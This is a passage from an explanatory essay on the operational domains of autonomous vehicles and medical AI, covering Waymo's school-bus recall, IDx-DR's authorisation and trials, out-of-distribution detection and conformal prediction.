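Stopping may be safe for one car, but it can create a different danger when many cars do it, such as blocking a fire engine's route. Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic in December 2025 when a power failure put out San Francisco's traffic lights. SFist's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026) describes dozens of them sitting motionless in gridlock on the Fourth of July. The bill would let authorities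 keep robotaxis out of an emergency scene by marking it on a digital map, in effect shrinking the cars' domain while they are on the road.

An X-ray program has an easier fallback, since it can leave the image for a radiologist. The cost is a longer wait.

### Intended use in medicine

Medical regulators set limits by authorising a device for an *intended use*. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. The software decides whether to refer a patient to a specialist, and no clinician has to interpret the images. Its makers had tested it in a prospective trial.

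| Part | Terms of the 2018 authorisation |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Detecting more than mild diabetic retinopathy |
| Population | Adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy |
| User and setting | Health-care providers, including in practices without an eye specialist |
| Device | Images from one camera model, the Topcon NW400 |
| Patients to exclude | Those who are pregnant, have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, have symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, or have certain other eye conditions |

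The exclusion for pregnancy follows from the product's recommendation that patients with a negative result return in twelve months. Retinopathy can progress quickly during pregnancy, so a year may be too long. The software can't enforce this limit because a photograph of the retina doesn't show whether the patient is pregnant, so somebody has to ask before taking the picture. A clinic that also removed its staff from this step would lose part of what keeps the system within its domain.

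Doctors in the US may generally use an authorised device off-label, meaning outside its intended use, but the manufacturer generally may not promote it for that purpose. Screening a 16-year-old with IDx-DR would be off-label. The result might well be right, but the error rate measured in adults would be weak evidence of that.

### Ranges and frequencies in aviation

The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the conditions at two levels. The *operational domain* applies to the whole system, and the ODD applies to the machine-learning component inside it. If a component finds the runway in camera images, for example, the operational domain might specify daylight approaches to certain airports, and the ODD might specify the distance, angle and brightness at which the runway appears. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of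 another, as with the shuttle's lower speed in rain.

EASA also wants developers to state how often the values within each range occur, since a system can stay inside every limit while the mix of cases changes. If it rained during 2% of the shuttle's tests but rains 10% of the time on its route, rain is five times as common in use. By the bound in the previous section, the shuttle's error rate could be up to five times the tested one, even if it performs no worse in either rain or dry weather than it did in the tests.

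### Enlarging a domain

Companies often start with a small domain and extend it later. *ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes two other extensions, to another region and to another field with different rules, as when a warehouse vehicle starts to use public roads. To avoid repeating all the safety work, the institute proposes recording which conditions each piece of evidence depends on, so that software can identify the evidence that needs attention when a condition changes.

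Suppose the shuttle's operator wants to run it at night. The door and brake tests still apply because they don't depend on light, but the operator has to repeat the tests of how well the cameras detect pedestrians and cyclists. It also has to repeat the rain tests in the dark, since wet roads reflect headlights and the daytime results don't cover rain and darkness together.

All this assumes that the software stays the same, since old evidence carries over most easily when a domain grows without any change to the system. Developers would probably retrain the model on night-time images, which could change how it behaves by day, so they would have to repeat the daytime tests too.

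The operator then needs a way to measure how well its tests cover the larger domain. Rabe's doctoral research plan, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes dividing the ODD into scenarios and counting the recordings that match each one. *Completeness* concerns whether every scenario has any data, *sufficient support* whether each has at least a chosen minimum, and *distribution* whether the data represent the domain without bias. If the shuttle's domain had 40 scenarios, 38 with some data and 30 with at least the chosen minimum of 100 recordings, its completeness would be 95%, but only 75% of scenarios would have sufficient support. These figures depend on how finely the developer divides the domain, so merging day and night into one scenario would raise the coverage without any new tests.

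HORIBA MIRA suggests learning more from each test by recording errors that happened to do no harm. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement, the test should still count as a failure.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose a domain has ten attributes, such as rain, light and type of junction, with four values each. The number of combinations is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

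Testing each combination once, at one test a minute around the clock, would take about two years. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% in every combination takes 3,000 tests of each without a failure, or about 6,000 years. Five more attributes would multiply the number of combinations by 1,024. Some combinations are impossible, such as snow at 30°C, but removing them does not change the scale of the problem.

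Engineers can instead make sure that every *pair* of values occurs in at least one test. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. This method finds a fault that occurs whenever rain and darkness coincide, but it can miss one that also requires a cyclist. It is also likely to miss a failure that happens only one time in a hundred under the same conditions, because the system will usually pass a single test.

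### Conditions that nobody named

An ODD contains only the conditions that someone thought to write down, but a machine-learning model can depend on anything in its input, so covering every listed condition doesn't protect against one that is missing. Nobody would have listed "metal marker in the corner of the image" as an operating condition for Zech's pneumonia networks, or "no chest drain" for the pneumothorax network.

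The safety standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example because a camera can't see through glare. It divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers shrink the known hazardous group by improving the system or restricting its use. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, varied testing and experience on the road, and repeat the process until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

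UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about safety. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) explains that the argument covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the organisation's processes. UL 4600 also calls for indicators that show when a claim proves false in use, so a company that claims its cars always stop for red lights has to count any failures to stop.

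Neither standard gives developers a complete list, but a developer can estimate how incomplete its list is. I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple formula for this in 1953. If a company has recorded n unusual events, and N₁ kinds of event have occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

With 10,000 events and 50 kinds seen only once, about 1 in 200 future events would be of a kind the company has never recorded. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that staff recognise new kinds of events. The count leaves out any shortcut that nobody has noticed. So the objection still holds against a fixed list, but it is weaker if the developer keeps looking for new conditions and can restrict the system when it finds them.

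### Waymo's school-bus recall

A failure inside a declared domain tests both standards. US drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights to load or unload children. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses every week, and its software had rules for them.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 the company released software that used a new method to predict other road users' intentions. The software could then classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, causing the car to drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software, so a longer list of road conditions would not have revealed it, and an earlier version could have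 passed every school-bus test.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected vehicles had new software by 17 November. The police had issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. This is roughly the process that ISO 21448 prescribes, in which the developer identifies an unknown hazard and removes it. But it took eight weeks, and the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* notice, or around 16 million miles in total.

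The fix also appears to have been incomplete. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four violations in Austin since the update. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

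One of the later cases had a different cause. According to the preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January. The car then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. An ODD does not normally cover remote staff. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends describing their role in a separate document on how the company will operate the service. A safety case under UL 4600 should also cover remote staff, because it includes the organisation's processes.

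If a safety case claims that a car will wait for a school bus, repeated violations refute the claim. The company can then repair the system, narrow the domain, or both. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, Topka (2025) emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request.

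Waymo had some grounds for refusing. It says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That comparison needs violations per encounter with a school bus, since there are far more human drivers than robotaxis. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. If Waymo stopped its service, some passengers would travel with human drivers, who have more crashes. But a temporary restriction around school-bus stops at those hours would probably have prevented few journeys, and Waymo could have lifted it once evidence showed that the repair worked.

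### Use outside the domain

A carefully defined domain has little effect if the owner can use the system outside it. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The NTSB found that Tesla had let him use Autopilot on a kind of road it was not designed for, and recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A similar crash killed another Florida driver in 2019. Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

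That argument depends on the driver paying attention, which the automation bias described earlier gives reason to doubt. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to add warnings and checks, including some for when Autopilot is used away from motorways. The update did not confine Autopilot to motorways, and in 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

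Other manufacturers restrict their systems by choice. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work only on roads that the companies have mapped in advance, according to Briefly's *Tesla would have to rein in FSD under new Democratic bill*. The *Stay in Your Lane Act*, which Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in December 2025, would make such restrictions compulsory for any system that steers and controls speed on a sustained basis. Each manufacturer would have to define and publish its system's operational design domain (ODD) and prevent the system from operating outside it, or face civil penalties.

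PolicySoup's *Stay in Your Lane Act* page lists the bill as still in committee, with no hearings. It will lapse unless it passes before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Land Line, *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*, 2026).

Even if the bill passed, manufacturers would define their own domains. They would have to limit these to conditions in which the system is designed to present "no more than an inconsequential risk", but they would not have to submit test results with the declaration or get NHTSA's approval before selling the car. The system would have to stay within the conditions it was designed for, but it might not have been tested in them.

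## Can a system tell that it has left the conditions it was tested in?

A limit on where a system may act works only if something detects when the system crosses it. For conditions identified in advance, a simple check is often enough. A rain sensor can measure rainfall, GPS can show whether a shuttle is on its mapped loop, and simple software can reject a blurred X-ray. Engineers can test these checks directly, for instance by spraying water on the rain sensor.

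Checks on conditions such as location and weather don't reveal gaps in what a model has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, and a check on the car's location would catch it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it if it appears in only a few training images. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such cases by measuring how much each input differs from the training data.

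### Confidence and distance

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence. An image classifier computes a raw score z for each category it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

1. Run the image through the classifier and compute the probabilities.
2. Take the largest one as the confidence.
3. Flag the image if its confidence is below a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of familiar images pass.

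If the raw scores for cat, dog and horse are 4, 1 and 0, the confidence in "cat" is 94%. The probabilities have to add up to 1 across the known categories, so even for a photograph of a chair, all the probability is divided among cat, dog and horse. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 14, 11 and 10 would give the same 94%. Confidence therefore measures how much better one category fits than the others, not how well any of them fits.

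A distance-based detector compares the image with the training examples instead:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the features of each, meaning the numbers that one of its last layers computes.
2. For each category, calculate the average μ of every feature and its usual spread σ.
3. Compute the features h of the new image and its distance d from each category's average.
4. Flag the image if even the nearest category is further away than a threshold.

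If the features vary independently, the distance is

d² = Σ (h(i) − μ(i))² / σ(i)²

so a deviation counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. A difference of 3 adds 36 to d² if the usual spread is 0.5, but only 0.25 if the spread is 6. The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for features that vary together. By this measure a chair can be far from every category, even if "cat" is the nearest. But the network learned its features for its own task. If training made it ignore the difference between two scanners, images from a new scanner may look familiar when they shouldn't.

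### Confidence fails when it matters most

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of estimating confidence. They distorted test photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. They then measured the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. These are the results for small photographs in ten categories:

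| Method | Median calibration error | Exceeded in the worst quarter of corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted confidence | 12.7 points | 28.8 points |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 points | 18.0 points |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 points | 11.0 points |

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on validation data. It worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images, but its calibration error grew as the distortion got stronger. On advertising data, its probabilities were worse than the unadjusted ones when the data shifted. Good calibration in a validation study is therefore weak evidence of good calibration elsewhere.

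An ensemble averages the predictions of networks that start training from different random values. It probably did better because such networks tend to agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data, as in D'Amour's work on underspecification, and averaging conflicting predictions lowers the confidence. But Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mix that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

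### How often do current detectors miss?

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They found 655 images in its validation set that belong to none of the categories, including a photograph of a Denison barb, a type of fish, labelled as an electric ray. They paired eight classifiers with 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images and set each threshold to flag 5% of familiar images by mistake. The best combination, which used a form of Mahalanobis distance, missed 64.4% of the unfamiliar images.

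Detectors' miss rate on unfamiliar images depends heavily on what the images show. With one strong classifier, it was 1.2% for photographs of plants, 16.9% for a set that researchers had checked by hand, and 65.0% for the new images. These figures are optimistic because the team picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results. The classifier's confidence alone was not the best detector for any of the sets.

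The new images are unusually difficult, since they had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. But plausible mistakes are also the dangerous ones. In a queue of chest X-rays, a rare disease that resembles a common one is harder to catch than an X-ray of a foot.

Some models compare an image with written labels, so the team could add labels for objects outside the 1,000 categories. The lowest miss rate was 51.3% when the added labels were look-alikes suggested by a language model, and 6.0% when they were the correct names of the test objects. Most of the misses with the suggested labels were therefore due to gaps in the list, which is also the weakness of a named check.

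A detector's alarms are harder to use when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 images are unfamiliar. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 495 familiar images. It also catches about 99 of the unfamiliar ones if they are as easy to detect as the plants, but only 35 if they are as hard as the mislabelled photographs. In the hard case, 93% of its alarms are false and it misses 65 unfamiliar images.

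Results can be worse outside photography. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Over 264 test settings, every detector that had no labelled examples of unfamiliar cases had a median AUROC within 0.01 of guessing. Even a detector with a good AUROC may raise the alarm too late to be useful, for example in a moving vehicle. In tests of systems that learn to act by trial and error, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found detectors that separated normal from abnormal situations well but were slow to cross their alarm thresholds.

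### Why no detector works everywhere

Better engineering can't remove the problem entirely. Fang, Li and colleagues call detection learnable if, with enough training data, a detector comes close to the best achievable performance on whatever unfamiliar cases turn up. They proved that detection is not learnable if those cases can come from any distribution at all (*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2024, which extends their 2022 paper on the same question).

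One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. Suppose that 10% of familiar X-rays and 50% of unfamiliar ones are dark, and that a detector has no other way to tell the dark ones apart. If 1% of all images are unfamiliar, then 1,000 images include 99 dark familiar ones and five dark unfamiliar ones, so the detector makes fewer mistakes by accepting dark images. If half of all images are unfamiliar, there are 50 dark familiar images and 250 dark unfamiliar ones, so it makes fewer mistakes by flagging them. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so developers can't use them to work out which rule makes fewer mistakes.

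Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap. Any finite training set has gaps, and a system can't tell from the data whether a gap arose by chance or because familiar cases never fall in it. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. The low miss rate for plants fits this finding.

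Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic. They show that several become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the number of training examples needed vary with the kind of unfamiliar case. This improves the theory, but a hospital that doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar case is coming also doesn't know how many examples it needs. It can't buy a detector for "anything unusual" and has to decide which kinds of case the detector should catch.

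### Letting the system decide fewer cases

A system abstains when it declines to decide a case and passes it to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every confidence threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. If confidence is a good guide to accuracy, selective risk falls as coverage falls. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 study of ImageNet by Geifman and El-Yaniv, in which a network operating at 60% coverage left the right answer out of its top five guesses in 2% of the cases it decided.

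Here is an invented example for 1,000 X-rays, before and after a hospital changes its scanner:

| Coverage | Errors in validation | Errors with the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| 80% | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 105 of 800 (13%) |
| 50% | 5 of 500 (1%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

In validation, the 200 least confident answers included 80 of the 100 errors, so passing them to a radiologist cut the error rate among the remaining answers to a quarter of what it had been overall. With the new scanner, the 200 least confident answers include only 45 of the 150 errors. The software still defers 200 images, so a hospital that tracked only the number of deferrals would not notice that more errors were getting through.

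*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found this pattern in a cancer-detection test on images from a different hospital. As the shift grew, the classifiers no longer singled out the difficult cases when abstaining, and became "over-confidently wrong". Temperature scaling improved calibration but not abstention, probably because it hardly changes which cases have the lowest confidence. Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, even halving the coverage leaves an error rate of 12%.

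A shift can also lower the system's confidence, so that it defers more images. This is safer for the deferred patients but harder on the staff. Suppose the software handles 1,000 images a day and defers 20%, and the radiologists have time for 250. If an outbreak or a new scanner raises the share to 45%, they receive 450 images a day and are 1,400 behind after a week. The deferred images are also likely to take longer than average because they include the hardest ones. If the radiologists hurry to keep up, they will miss more errors, and abstention will become less safe just as more patients depend on their review. A hospital should therefore plan for the highest deferral rate it might face, not the average in the validation study.

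### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. Let α be the share of cases in which the range may miss the right answer. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train a model on one set of cases.
2. Use it to predict n further cases with known answers, called calibration cases, and record the size of each error.
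3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose a hospital predicts how long patients will stay, has 99 calibration cases and accepts a miss rate of 10%. It takes the 90th smallest error. If that is three days and the model predicts a stay of five days, the range is two to eight days. The guarantee is

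1 − α ≤ P(the range contains the true value) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit assumes that no two errors are equal. It works because the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it is among the smallest 90 with a probability of 90%. The model doesn't have to be good. A poor one just produces wide ranges.

The argument requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. This is a weaker requirement than independent cases from one distribution, but a new patient from a different population still fails to meet it. The guarantee therefore assumes a form of premise 2, that the cases in use resemble the validation cases, so it can't be evidence for that premise.

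### Correcting for covariate shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee for covariate shift. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how much more common such inputs have become:

w(*x*) = P′(*x*) / P(*x*)

The hospital weights the new case the same way but treats its error as infinite. It then moves up the sorted list until the cases it has passed make up 90% of the total weight, and sets q to the error it has reached.

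The team tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage (the share of ranges that contain the true value). Ordinary conformal prediction reached 90.2% without a shift, but only 82.2% when they changed the mix of inputs. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%. In practice nobody knows the true weights, so the team also estimated them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which doesn't require the right answers. Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%.

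Weighting makes the calibration data less informative. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

If a group grows from 10% to 55% of patients, its weight is 5.5 and everyone else's is 0.5, so 100 calibration cases are only as informative as about 31 equally weighted ones. If the new case alone has more than 10% of the total weight, the range becomes infinitely wide. That amounts to abstaining, which is right for a very unusual patient, but it happens only if the estimated weight is high enough.

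*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that weighted conformal prediction needs accurate weights and a shift that really is a covariate shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes another weighted version for changes in the base rate, but a hospital still has to know which kind of shift it faces.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even when all the assumptions hold, the 90% is an average over cases. If coverage is 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, the average is 90%. If a hospital has enough cases from a group it has identified, it can calibrate separately for that group, but it can't do this for every kind of patient. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method guaranteeing 90% for each individual input, whatever the distribution, would have to give ranges of infinite average length.

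The 90% average also includes cases that the system doesn't decide. For a yes-or-no question, the method gives a set that can contain "normal", "abnormal" or both, and software might act only when the set contains one answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get both answers and 400 get one. A set with both always contains the right answer, so all 100 permitted misses could fall among the 400. The software would then be wrong in 25% of the cases it decided, without breaking its 90% guarantee. A hospital that wants to limit those errors has to measure the error rate in those cases, called the selective risk, directly.

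The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and the hospital can't tell in which direction.

### How much authority can a detector support?

Hodge and colleagues argue that higher levels of autonomy need stronger safety assurance, and that out-of-distribution detection is a crucial part of it. How much a detector contributes depends on how often it misses unfamiliar cases. Suppose that 1% of cases are unfamiliar and that the system gets half of them wrong, both among those the detector catches and among those it misses. In 10,000 cases, the system would make 50 errors on unfamiliar cases without a detector, about 33 if the detector misses 65% of them, and fewer than one if it misses 1.2%. The same detector could therefore justify a lot of extra authority or hardly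 any, depending on which unfamiliar cases occur.

A detector that examines one input at a time cannot detect some changes. After a concept shift, when the correct output for a given input has changed, the inputs can look exactly as they did in training. When the base rate changes, each input may look ordinary, and the change appears only across many cases.

A detector also needs its own validation study, on the kinds of shift it is meant to catch. A hospital could set the threshold using familiar images, then test the detector on children's X-rays, images from other scanners and diseases that were absent from training. It should choose the detector without using some of these kinds of shift, because the benchmark results show how much the choice can inflate measured performance. The hospital should report the miss rate for each kind separately. If the detector catches all of 300 children's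 X-rays, the rule of three puts its miss rate for them below 1%, but that bound doesn't apply to images from a new scanner. The hospital should also test for false alarms under shift, since a harmless change in image brightness could cause the detector to send every X-ray to the radiologists.

With such results, a hospital could let software report adults' X-rays unattended and use the detector as a backup to catch children's images that enter the queue by mistake. The detector would not justify letting the software report images from a scanner it has not been tested on. The detector might not flag those images, and even if it did, the hospital would know only that they were unfamiliar, not whether the software reads them correctly.

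## What does a prospective trial show that past data cannot?

A hospital with a new scanner can test whether its software reads the images correctly in two ways. It can collect images for a few months and test the software on them afterwards, or it can run the software on new patients as they arrive. The two designs test different premises of the argument that measured reliability justifies letting the software act on its own. The premises concern (1) the error rate in validation, (2) how closely validation cases resemble cases in use, (3) the stability of the system and its surroundings, and (4) whether the error rate is acceptable for the authority the software would be given.

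| Design | What happens | Premise it mainly tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective study | The system processes stored cases | 1 | Whether live data look the same |
| Silent trial | The system processes live cases, but its output doesn't affect them | 2, for the data | How people respond to the output |
| Prospective accuracy study | The intended users run the system on new patients, and experts establish the right answers | 2, for the data and the users | Whether patients are better off |
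| Randomised trial | Chance decides whose care the system influences | 4, by comparing outcomes with current care | Other places and later versions |
| Stepped introduction | Sites start using the system one after another, in random order | 3, across sites and months | Changes that come after the study |

Stored records can make a system look better than it is by giving it information too early. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 9:30. If the hospital's database files the result under 8:00, a retrospective test of an 8:30 prediction may include a result that nobody had yet. In a silent trial, the model has to make the prediction without it. A silent trial also includes patients with missing records or blurred images, whom researchers often leave out of stored datasets.

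If software prompts staff for a better photograph, a completely silent trial can't show whether they can take one. That requires a study in which the intended users operate the system.

### The trial behind IDx-DR

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a prospective trial of IDx-DR, the retinal software that the FDA authorised in 2018. Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care practices in the US. Staff at the practices, who had never photographed an eye, took the pictures after four hours of training. The software's maker funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and held the results, so the maker could not change anything or see the data before the trial ended.

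To establish the right answers, certified photographers took a second set of pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with a scan of its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's output.

The team decided in advance that the trial would succeed if it ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. They hoped for a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 82.5%.

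| | Had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The measured sensitivity was above the target, but its confidence interval extended below 85%, so the trial showed only that the true sensitivity is very probably above 75%.

Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software missed 25 of them. Those 25 made up 4.3% of the 581 patients it cleared. The team had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to get enough true cases. Among the 500 patients recruited without this step, 19% had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of all 819. At the 19% rate, about 3% of cleared patients would have it. The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form.

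### Images the software could not use

IDx-DR checks each photograph and prompts the operator to take another if the quality is too low. The operators could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. About 65% of patients needed only one attempt, and 24% needed the drops. Of the 852 patients whom the experts had graded, 33 (4%) got no result from the software, and ten of those had the disease. If the ten count as misses, the sensitivity is 83%. A clinic can avoid missing such patients by referring everyone without a result.

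Another 40 patients had no complete expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%, still enough for the trial to succeed.

An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on stored images. The experts in that earlier study judged the same photographs as the software, so damage outside the frame could not count as a miss. Part of the ten-point difference therefore comes from the trial's stricter test. Patients in practices may also have been harder to assess than those in the stored dataset, and novices took the photographs.

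### Did the trial test the authority that the FDA granted?

No clinician corrected the software's output in the trial or in the use that the FDA authorised, so the trial measured the software's own error rate. The trial's patients, camera, operator training and choice between referral and no referral also closely matched those in the later use.

The software sent its diagnoses to a research contractor, not to the patients or their doctors. In that respect, this was a silent trial, although the operators did see the software's requests for better photographs. The trial could not show whether flagged patients saw a specialist or whether fewer of them lost their sight.

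Premise 4 also depends on the alternative to using the software. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same grading standard. A later randomised trial, ACCESS, tested whether autonomous software helps more people get screened. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, it raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. An accuracy study could not have found that benefit, though higher screening completion does not by itself show that more patients keep their sight.

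### IDx-DR after its authorisation

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that over 1,000 clinics use the system. The system's results have varied a lot between later studies. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used it on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital, and only 63% got a result. Staff could not get a full set of images from 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%.

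The researchers did not allow eye drops or let staff retake images that the software had rejected, because they wanted to imitate a busy clinic without an eye doctor. In the American trial, the first attempt succeeded for 65% of patients, close to the 63% in Germany. Retakes and drops therefore probably explain much of the gap between Germany's 63% and the American trial's 96%. But the German patients were also more seriously ill, and some were photographed with a different camera, which failed to produce a full set of images for 40% of 47 patients.

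Patients whose images the software rejected were 61 years old on average, compared with 46 for those who got a result. The staff also failed to get a full set of images from about a third of the patients with severe retinopathy. A clinic that judged the software only by its completed tests would therefore leave out many of the patients who most needed a test.

Hunfeld and colleagues compared the completed tests with an ophthalmologist's examination and found that the software had rated the disease too severe in 41.0% of patients and too mild in 4.8%. It underrated severe disease in only two patients. Only one ophthalmologist examined each patient, and specialists often disagree about mild and moderate cases, so not every mismatch is the software's error.

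The operator's practice also mattered. On a medical student's first day with the camera, the software rejected the images of 46.9% of patients, and by the fourth day it rejected none. After a 196-day break, the rate rose to 18.8%. A test on stored images, which are usually taken by experienced staff, would not have shown this.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR found 141 of the 142 patients who needed a referral, but it flagged 332 of all 758 patients, a specificity of about 69%. Those figures exclude 84 patients whose images IDx-DR could not use. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study with a sensitivity of 79% to 91% and a specificity of 85% to 94%, depending on the grading standard. The pivotal trial is still good evidence for clinics that follow its procedure with similar patients, but a clinic that skips the retakes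 and eye drops can expect many more patients without a result.

### Google's retinal system in Thailand

Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, so software that reads retinal photographs would be useful there. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested Google's system on stored images from the national screening programme. The system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's human graders.

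The researchers left out 4,595 of 29,943 images because the software, the human grader or both could not grade them, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. They also sent images to an expert panel mainly when the software and the grader disagreed. After checking a sample of the images on which the two agreed, they estimated that sensitivity would have been 86% for the software and 61% for the graders if the panel had judged every image.

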